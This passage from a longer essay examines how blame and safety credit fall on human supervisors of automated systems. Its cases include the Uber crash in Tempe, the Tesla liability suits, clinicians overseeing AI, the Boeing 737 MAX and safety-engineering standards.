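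The manufacturer may meanwhile encourage people to neglect the duty. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged the video. Robertson calls the driver's position a double bind, because the company's advertising invites the driver to relax, but after a crash the company cites its instruction not to.

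The machine may also hand over too late. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) mentions that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, well below the average takeover time in simulators. A late handover does not excuse every driver, because a Level 2 driver should have been watching all along and may have had a clear view of the danger. But it leaves the driver formally in control at impact.

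After an accident, investigators and reporters look for a cause, and the last person who could have acted is easy to find. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* analysed press reports from 2015 to 2025. About 80 per cent of the reports on partly automated cars gave a single contributing factor. Single-cause reports were slightly more common for ordinary cars, so the habit of naming one cause did not begin with automation. Distracted driving made up 28.7 per cent of the factors reported for partly automated cars, compared with 9.8 per cent for other vehicles. The difference could mean that automation distracts drivers, as the research on complacency suggests, or that reporters look for distraction when a car was supposed to have a supervisor, and press reports are not enough to tell which.

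### Blame in experiments

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people take a driver's ability into account. They gave each of 250 participants one of five descriptions of a crash. In each description, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to. Some participants read that the driver had been fully attentive, and others that the driver had been choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

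Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver any less for that or shift blame to the manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 points higher than the car's. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had decided to read. Distraction added only about 10 points, so even the attentive driver got most of the blame.

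However, the question was about responsibility in general, so some participants may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job. They would be correct about role responsibility, but this need not imply that the driver deserved punishment.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked Americans eligible for jury service to divide the fault between a person and a machine. In the first set of experiments, participants read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how difficult the situation was, how much the driver had practiced recently, and how long the driver had been in control. In the second set, they read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 when $5,000 was more usual, and auditors later suspected racial bias. The recommendation came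 from an AI in one version and a human expert in the other. A score of 0 put the fault on the driver or judge, 100 on the other party, and 50 on both equally.

| Who shared the fault | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver and the AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver and the company that made the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge and AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge and human expert | 65 | 46.8 |

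"Fumble bias" is Avery's term for the tendency to fault the person who receives control from a machine. In another version of the car experiment, the result was the same whether the question was about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

The effect in the car results looks large but is hard to interpret as a bias. In some of the reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, and blaming the driver for such a crash is reasonable. Also, none of the reports described one human driver handing over to another. The bail experiment did compare a machine adviser with a human one, and the judge's duties were the same in both versions. The judge took about 9 points more of the fault when the adviser was a machine. This is better evidence that automation itself moves blame, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

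Avery attributes this to people looking for someone capable of wrongdoing. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63 out of 100, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and entities with higher ratings tended to receive more fault. Telling people that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage may counteract this. In a further experiment with 80 people, the average score in the AI version was 38.3, but 49.4 among those who read this information first. However, the text said outright that such arrangements set people up to fail, and a court might not let a jury hear anything so one-sided.

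However, Robertson cites an experiment in which sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded higher damages when the vehicle caused the accident. The judges were comparing a machine's accident with a person's, whereas when a supervised car crashes, both have failed in the same accident.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the car and take over in an emergency.

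The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives most of the sequence, and *Blind Spot* adds some details of what the software did:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. |
| 1.5 s | The software planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object. |
| Shortly afterwards | The software identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. |
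| About 1 s | Vasquez looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 s | The car alerted her that it was slowing down. |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez began to steer. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had repeatedly reclassified her and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It also could not brake hard, because Uber had disabled its emergency manoeuvres for being erratic and relied on the operator to make them instead. Yet the car did not warn the operator until a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for anyone to react.

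However, Vasquez did not need a warning to see Herzberg. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was travelling at 45 mph when it detected Herzberg roughly 110 metres away. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the police concluded that the phone had been streaming a television show.

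The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

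The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Prosecutors and the public reached their own conclusions about fault. Elish notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, and wrote in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Jones Day notes that the letter gave no reasons. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment nearly three years later and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

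The Tempe crash, often cited as the clearest example of a moral crumple zone, fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had a duty that she could have performed, so her role was not a fiction in the sense used here. The criminal blame does fit, because investigators found failures by the driver, the company and the state, but only the driver got a criminal record. Automation may not be the reason. If a delivery driver kills someone while looking at a phone, prosecutors will often charge the driver while the employer pays compensation. Tempe differed in that automation created a job that made inattention more likely, and the employer did little to prevent it.

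### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues expect something similar in medicine. They use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal consequences of an AI's recommendation without having had much part in producing it. Usually, a program recommends a treatment based on a patient's electronic records, and the clinician either accepts it or makes their own decision. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and says that the clinician may be legally accountable for it.

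The main argument is that a clinician is easier to sue than a software developer. A patient who sues the developer in England has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which requires expensive experts. The relevant statute dates from 1987 and may not cover software supplied without hardware. Courts applying it also assess a product as it was when supplied, so later updates may not count. A negligence claim against a clinician needs less evidence. The hospital will normally pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician could in theory recover some of the money from the developer, unless the developer's contract rules that out.

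The hospital may therefore pay the compensation while the clinician is still found at fault, which can affect their career and health. Lawton and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not cite a series of cases in which courts have treated clinicians this way. Their lead author, head of clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares himself "a potential liability sink".

The argument reached a wider medical audience in 2026, when *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) appeared in the BMJ. It argues that having clinicians approve an AI's output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, but the software flags it as probable cancer. A doctor who follows the software may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. One who overrules it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable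 for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

That imbalance affects safety as well as fairness. If overruling the machine takes more work and carries more legal risk than following it, a cautious doctor will follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Doctors already defer too readily in some settings. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance.

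### The strike on a school in Minab

In war, the public may not learn what the supervisor did. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

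Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people may have been working in parallel. A human could have approved every strike without the time or information to question any of them. Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened in Minab.

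### When the manufacturer pays

Carmakers often maintain that a driver who must supervise the car is fully responsible for what it does. Robertson argues that this is probably wrong under existing American law. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the user was careless, and Robertson considers three kinds of defect:

- **A manufacturing defect** is a departure from the company's own specification, such as a typing error that turns a 25 mph limit into 255.
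- **A design defect** exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Inattention is foreseeable, so a plaintiff can argue that the car should have monitored its driver better.
- **A warning defect** exists if the instructions were inadequate. If people are unlikely to follow any warning, and a safer design is feasible, the company has to adopt the design.

In most states a jury then divides the liability between the parties, so a driver's negligence reduces the manufacturer's share without necessarily removing it.

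In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. In 2019 the driver's Tesla, on Autopilot, had gone through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while he was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

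The verdict only partly supports each side of the argument. The jury gave the driver, as supervisor, most of the blame, as Avery's experiments would predict. But naming a supervisor did not protect Tesla, which the jury ordered to pay nearly three times the driver's share of the compensation.

One verdict is weak evidence of the usual outcome, though. Robertson cites figures showing that between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims against drivers ended each year in the US since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product liability cases against carmakers. The gap shows how much more familiar claims against drivers are, but it doesn't measure how often manufacturers escape liability, because most of those drivers had no automation to blame. Suing the manufacturer can also require experts to examine software that the company treats as a trade secret.

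Robertson also discusses a case in which the manufacturer might not be liable at all. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers supervise a car well and halve their risk of crashing, while 10 per cent supervise badly and double theirs. Total crashes fall to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 of the original number. A court would be unlikely to call the design defective if it made driving significantly safer overall, although it might find the warnings inadequate. Yet the bad supervisors would have about 31 per cent of the remaining crashes, and if the court found no defect, they alone would be liable for them.

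European law is shifting liability towards the manufacturer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive. The directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would remove some of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe, but not in England, which is outside the EU.

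### Whether blame makes people watch more carefully

A defender of the present arrangements could argue that even if supervisors get more than their share of blame, the threat of it keeps them alert. Some evidence for this comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. They noticed more of the events the aid had missed and rejected more of its bad advice.

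An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues was less encouraging, because telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

The students' task also differed from most supervision in ways that made accountability more likely to work. They had the information they needed to catch the errors, the session was short, and they knew beforehand what they would have to justify. A threat can make people use abilities they already have, but it cannot give a loan officer facts about an applicant or a driver another second to brake. It is also unclear whether a larger threat would help over months of uneventful driving, since drivers already risk their own lives by not watching, and those in the BlueCruise crashes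 still looked away.

Some simple arithmetic shows why threats weaken as machines improve. Suppose watching closely costs a supervisor the equivalent of £1 an hour in effort and boredom, and raises the chance of catching a failure by half. A supervisor who cares only about the penalty will watch closely if

penalty × failures per hour × 0.5 > £1.

If the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, a penalty above £2,000 is enough. If it fails once in 100,000 hours, the penalty must exceed £200,000, which is more than many employees could pay. Real supervisors also care about the people they might hurt, but that motive is also weaker when failures are rare.

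Blaming the supervisor can itself cause harm. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to turn the software off to avoid being held responsible for it, which would eliminate its benefits along with its errors. Clinicians involved in harmful incidents may also develop depression or post-traumatic stress. They often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made its recommendation.

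Blaming the supervisor may miss the people who can do most to reduce the risk. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped disabling the Volvo's warning and braking systems when its own software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Prosecuting Vasquez could not have produced either change. Uber made them without facing criminal charges, so a public investigation and the loss of its reputation may have been enough pressure.

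### A ceiling on penalties

Penalties can instead fall on the company that promises supervision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large such a penalty can be. A client who buys AI-produced work cannot tell from a good result whether a competent person stood ready to correct a bad one. The provider can make the promise credible by agreeing to pay a sum *L* if the work fails. If the loss is *v*, and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the agreed sum covers the loss on average only if

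*L* ≥ *v* ÷ *θ*.

If the loss is £100,000 and there is an even chance of proving the failure, the provider has to promise £200,000, twice the loss. The multiple increases if the person checking the work relies on the same AI model that produced it, because the checker will tend to make the same mistakes as the model and a failure will be harder to prove.

Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss. English courts have allowed it since 2015 if the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The model supposes that the interest is the survival of real human oversight, which leads to a circle. Clients will pay for oversight only if courts enforce promises large enough to make it credible, and courts will see an interest to protect only if clients are paying for it. If *m* is the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce, the multiple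 they actually enforce is

*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*),

where *F*(*m*) is the share of contracts for which *m* is large enough, and *λ* is the most that the law will add to plain compensation. When *m* is 1, no contract qualifies, because no failure is certain to be proved. The courts then enforce only compensation, which confirms what the market expected.

The tipping point is a multiple of 1.77, using figures chosen to represent England. Above that multiple, expectations and rulings raise each other, and below it they fall back to 1. If insurance were withdrawn for long enough, the larger promises could therefore disappear, because courts would see no working market in oversight to protect. Restoring the insurance would not bring those promises back.

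The ceiling in the model is the largest penalty that courts will enforce. The model does not test whether the threat of a penalty makes a supervisor more attentive, and it takes the provider's ability to rescue failed work as given. Its parameters are calibrated from legal sources rather than estimated from data, and its author knows of no court that has yet recognised human oversight as an interest of this kind. However, the model does put the penalty on a company that can hire a second operator, as Uber could have done in Tempe and Vasquez could not.

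## How safety engineering counts a person as a safeguard

The fifth premise also includes the claim that naming a supervisor does not lower risk. Engineers who design chemical plants, reactors, aircraft and cars have to decide whether this is true of each system, because they must estimate how often accidents will happen, and a person is often one of the safeguards. If they expect too much of the person, they may build a machine that is not reliable enough.

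### Safety credit

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when needed. If a relief valve sticks shut in one overpressure incident out of 100, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. Safety credit is the reduction in risk that a safety analysis attributes to the safeguard. The valve reduces the risk by a factor of 100, and an operator who responds correctly to nine alarms out of ten reduces it by a factor of 10.

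In the process industries, engineers often combine these credits in a layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by each safeguard's probability of failure. The Process Improvement Institute (2011), a safety consultancy, lists four conditions for including a safeguard: it must be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, it must be able to do the job in time, someone must maintain it, and there must be evidence for the probability claimed.

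People have particular trouble meeting the last condition. If a fault occurs once in ten years, a plant would need a century to observe ten responses to it, and by then the staff would have changed several times. Drills provide more data, but operators usually know that a drill is coming. The institute calls estimating and measuring human error troublesome, and says this is one reason some companies give people no credit as safeguards.

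Engineers also rank safeguards by how much they depend on people. Suppose lorries deliver fuel to a tank that could overflow. The best solution is a tank too large for any delivery to fill. The next best is a switch that closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. The switch can break, but it works at any hour and technicians can test it. An alarm that alerts an operator to close the valve comes last, because the operator must be present, notice the alarm, understand it and act.

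### The arithmetic of a second safeguard

Suppose a dangerous fault arises 0.1 times a year. An automatic safeguard fails to stop it 1 time in 100, and a person who is meant to step in fails 1 time in 10. The expected frequency of harm is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Other assumptions give different results:

| The machine fails | The person fails | Harm per year | Once in |
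|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 2 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 1 time in 100 | no person | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 time in 1,000 | no person | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

If the person fails half the time rather than the assumed one time in ten, harm is five times as frequent as the analysis predicted. A failure rate that high is plausible, since the complacent participants in the flight simulation missed about two-thirds of the automation's failures. Even so, such a supervisor halves the risk compared with having nobody. A machine ten times more reliable would meet the original target without a supervisor, but it is hard to show that a machine is that reliable.

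### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry limits how much it relies on people to act quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for any fast-acting fault and then keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human action.

The British clock starts when the plant shows the operators that it needs a safety system. The association of western European regulators starts it slightly earlier, at the event that caused the trouble. A designer who wants to rely on the operators after that has to show that

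the longer of 30 minutes and the thinking time + the time to act < the time available.

"Thinking time" here covers detecting the problem, diagnosing it and planning a response. Suppose operators need 12 minutes for this and another 8 to start a cooling system by hand. The designer must still allow 30 minutes for thinking, which brings the total to 38. If cooling must start within 45 minutes, the designer can rely on the operators. If it must start within 25, the designer has to automate it, even though the operators would probably manage it in 20.

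The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without a full picture of what has happened. The figure does not come from timing operators because, ONR explains, any measured time would apply only to one event at one plant. An American standard, as GlobalSpec summarises it, is instead meant to give operators times within the range of "empirically valid response times". Measured times fit the task better, provided the people timed were under pressures like those of a real emergency.

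Operators may still act during the half-hour. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from stopping one that is working correctly, as operators did at Three Mile Island. In 1978, the year before the accident, the US regulator was already considering how much time operators need, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. Some plants at the time depended on operators to respond to certain faults.

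The British rule has exceptions. Owners of older plants can argue for earlier action case by case, and analysts who estimate the overall probability of an accident use realistic response times instead of the half-hour. ONR also suggests that a crane driver might get credit for responding much sooner. The driver is already controlling the load, the few possible faults are all obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Someone supervising a car has none of these advantages, because the car is doing the driving, it can go wrong in many ways, and the right response may be to brake, steer or do nothing.

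### Alarms in process plants

Safety assessments of chemical plants and refineries often count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safeguard. If a company claims a larger reduction, it must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. That system must meet IEC 61511, the demanding standard that also applies to automatic shutdown equipment.

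Even the smaller claim requires more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. HSE also lists EEMUA 191, an industry guide to designing and managing alarm systems, as a related document. HSE gives no figure for operator reliability, and warns that methods of estimating it need expert application and are prone to error. The factor of 10 is therefore the threshold for stricter rules, not a measurement of how reliable operators are.

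The credit also covers the equipment the operator relies on. A sensor has to detect the problem, the alarm has to sound, and the valve that the operator closes has to work. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that in its examples, even with a perfect operator, the arrangement would have a failure probability of 0.045 if this equipment belongs to the ordinary control system, or 0.024 if it meets safety standards. For the arrangement to fail no more than 1 time in 10, the operator would have to fail no more than about 1 time in 17 with the ordinary equipment, or 1 in 13 with the better equipment.

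Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises counting only one alarm per event as a safeguard in most cases, because the same operator sees all the alarms on the same display. Otherwise, a company could claim a tenfold risk reduction for each of two alarms, or a hundredfold in total, even though one distracted operator could miss both. A second alarm may count if it goes to a different operator who works independently.

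### Drivers who are expected to cope

Car engineers credit the driver in a less obvious way. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, they rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity**, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill.
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
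- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, for how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, engineers can rate a hazard C2 only if they expect at least 90 per cent of drivers to be able to avoid harm. If they expect fewer, they rate it C3.

Together, the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the company must develop the system. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, the company only has to follow its normal quality procedures. The standard presents the results as a table, but if none of the three ratings is zero, adding them up gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

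A common fault that could kill scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If drivers could hardly ever control it, it scores another 3, and the total of 10 means the system must meet level D. If engineers decide that drivers could control it easily, it scores only 1 more, and the total of 8 requires level B. A claim that drivers can cope therefore lowers the standard's requirements for the machine, although the levels are not failure probabilities, so nobody can convert the driver's contribution into a factor of 10 or 100.

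Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, show how much can depend on that claim. Working for the US road safety regulator, they assessed a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. They identified five hazards, including steering too little, steering too much and switching off unexpectedly. For Level 2 cars, they rated each hazard twice, once for a driver who was paying attention and once for a driver who was not:

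| Driver | Steering too much | The other four hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attentive | D | B |
| Level 2, inattentive | D | D |
| Level 3 | D | D |

The researchers included the inattentive driver because of reports that people were misusing Level 2 systems despite the warnings in the manuals. They also cite widely different estimates of how long such a driver needs to respond. In one study, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert, while other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road.

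A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the car has to be safer. A company that assumes its Level 2 drivers are watching can build most of the system to a lower standard, even if many of those drivers behave as though the car were Level 3. The San Antonio driver was one of them, although his crash involved braking rather than steering.

Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILs*, explain why engineers might be tempted to make such assumptions. The physics of a crash largely determines its severity, and people's driving habits determine exposure, so controllability is the main way to change the risk from a failure. The standard gives little help in gathering evidence of controllability, and published estimates of how long drivers take to start braking range from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds.

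Ellims and Monkhouse work for a company that makes electric motors for individual wheels. When one motor fails, the car pulls to one side. In 89 test runs with simulated faults, drivers generally corrected the steering within half a second, much as they would in a gust of wind. Ordinary driving had already taught them this response, so engineers had some reason to rely on it. The researchers were far less confident about emergencies that require thought, because a driver may need another second or more to do anything useful.

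### When one fault defeats both

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently. The correct figure for the person is the chance that they fail *when the machine has already failed*, which may be much higher than their overall failure rate.

Suppose the fuel tank's automatic valve and the operator's screen rely on the same gauge. If the gauge sticks at half full, the valve stays open and the screen shows nothing wrong. Even an operator who is excellent at responding to high readings will never see one.

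If a share *c* of the machine's failures have a cause that also defeats the person, and the person otherwise fails 1 time in 10, the earlier calculation becomes

0.1 × 0.01 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1].

When *c* is 0, harm occurs 0.0001 times a year, as before. If a tenth of the machine's failures also defeat the person, the figure nearly doubles to 0.00019. If half do, it is 0.00055, slightly worse than with an independent supervisor who misses half of all failures. If all do, the supervisor makes no difference and the figure is 0.001.

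The Patriot air defence system may have suffered from a shared failure of this kind. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically with operators monitoring it, but also attacked friendly forces an unacceptable number of times because it misclassified what it was tracking. Operators who see the outside world mainly through the system's display have little other information to show them that a classification is wrong.

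Complacency can also link the two failures, even when the person and the machine share no equipment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. In the version first delivered, a high reading from just one of the two sensors measuring this angle could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

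The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the pilots had three seconds to respond correctly.

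Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the nose drop and felt the controls become heavier. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had none of the other warnings that one would cause. AirlineRatings reported that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not examined repeated activations either.

Boeing rated the hazard as less serious because it expected pilots to cope, and the rating then shielded that expectation from scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times reports that because of the rating, MCAS did not undergo a more rigorous analysis, which might have revealed significant problems with the design.

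On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

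A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the tail motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit and warned them that the aircraft was diving.

In November 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to explain the symptoms and tell pilots to leave the motor off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar sensor fault soon after take-off. They discussed the switches and apparently turned the motor off, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on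 board died.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Two of the three flights crashed, though three flights are too few to calculate a failure rate. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also set off alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. Boeing had considered how pilots would respond to the tail moving, but not how they would respond when the faulty sensor caused other problems at the same time.

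Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* reports that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The first Lion Air crew managed this, though not immediately. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators put some of the blame on the pilots of the second flight, the airline's maintenance and a component supplier. But they also found that Boeing's design and the certification process had not adequately considered the likelihood of losing control. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that they told victims' families the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Flight manuals and training had also lacked guidance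 on MCAS.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It should require the same of other airliner makers and tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The FAA should also set standards for displays that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and require airliners to have them.

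Boeing revised MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The company also updated its manuals and pilot training. The new software relies much less on the pilots, because a single faulty sensor should no longer trigger MCAS.

Regulators still count pilots as a safeguard. In September 2026, the FAA delayed its approval of the largest 737 MAX, the MAX 10, to review a software problem (Pope, 2026, *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software*). *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a week later the agency decided the fault, in the navigation software, presented no risk "because pilots retain full control of the aircraft". The FAA also cited the indications that the crew would get. This may be reasonable, since pilots can easily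 correct many navigation errors, but it depends on how much time they have and what else is happening in the cockpit when the fault appears.

### An extra safeguard or a substitute

Many engineers would object to giving people no credit. The Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that a person's response to an alarm can be an excellent safeguard, because people can recognise false alarms and avoid needless shutdowns. Companies are reluctant to rely on people because people make mistakes, but instruments fail too. The earlier figures support this view, since even the supervisor who missed half of all failures halved the expected harm, provided they caused no new accidents.

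Counting a supervisor as a safeguard can make a system less safe if the company uses the supervisor to justify a cheaper machine. Suppose the company could meet its safety target with a machine that fails 1 time in 1,000, but instead chooses one that fails 1 time in 100 and assumes a supervisor will make up the difference. If the supervisor actually fails half the time, harm is five times as frequent as it would have been with the better machine and no supervisor. For the cheaper design to be at least as safe, the supervisor must fail no more than 1 time in 10. In general, the supervisor must reduce the risk by at least the same factor as the cheaper machine increases it.

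A supervisor lowers risk if the company would have built the same machine without one. But naming a supervisor can make the system more dangerous if the company relaxes the design because someone will be watching.

A company can avoid this by designing the machine as if nobody would supervise it, then adding a supervisor anyway. If the machine fails 1 time in 1,000, even the supervisor who misses half of its failures would reduce the expected harm to once in 20,000 years. The drawback is that a machine ten times more reliable costs more. If the company could have relied on a well-trained operator with plenty of time, the extra money might have prevented more harm elsewhere.

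## Whether more reliable machines can replace the supervisor

The argument's last premise is that a company whose machine is safe enough to run alone should not also pay someone to watch it, and should put the effort into better machines. To act on this advice, the company has to know how often the machine would fail on its own and how many of those failures the supervisor has been catching, and both are hard to find out.

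### The case for removing the supervisor

Bainbridge accepted the premise for failures that do their damage within seconds, as some do in a pressurised water reactor. She wanted a reliable automatic response to these, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers could not provide one, and the cost of failure was unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her rule excludes building it anyway and relying on an operator to react quickly. Uber made that choice when it disabled its test car's emergency manoeuvres and relied on Vasquez to make them.

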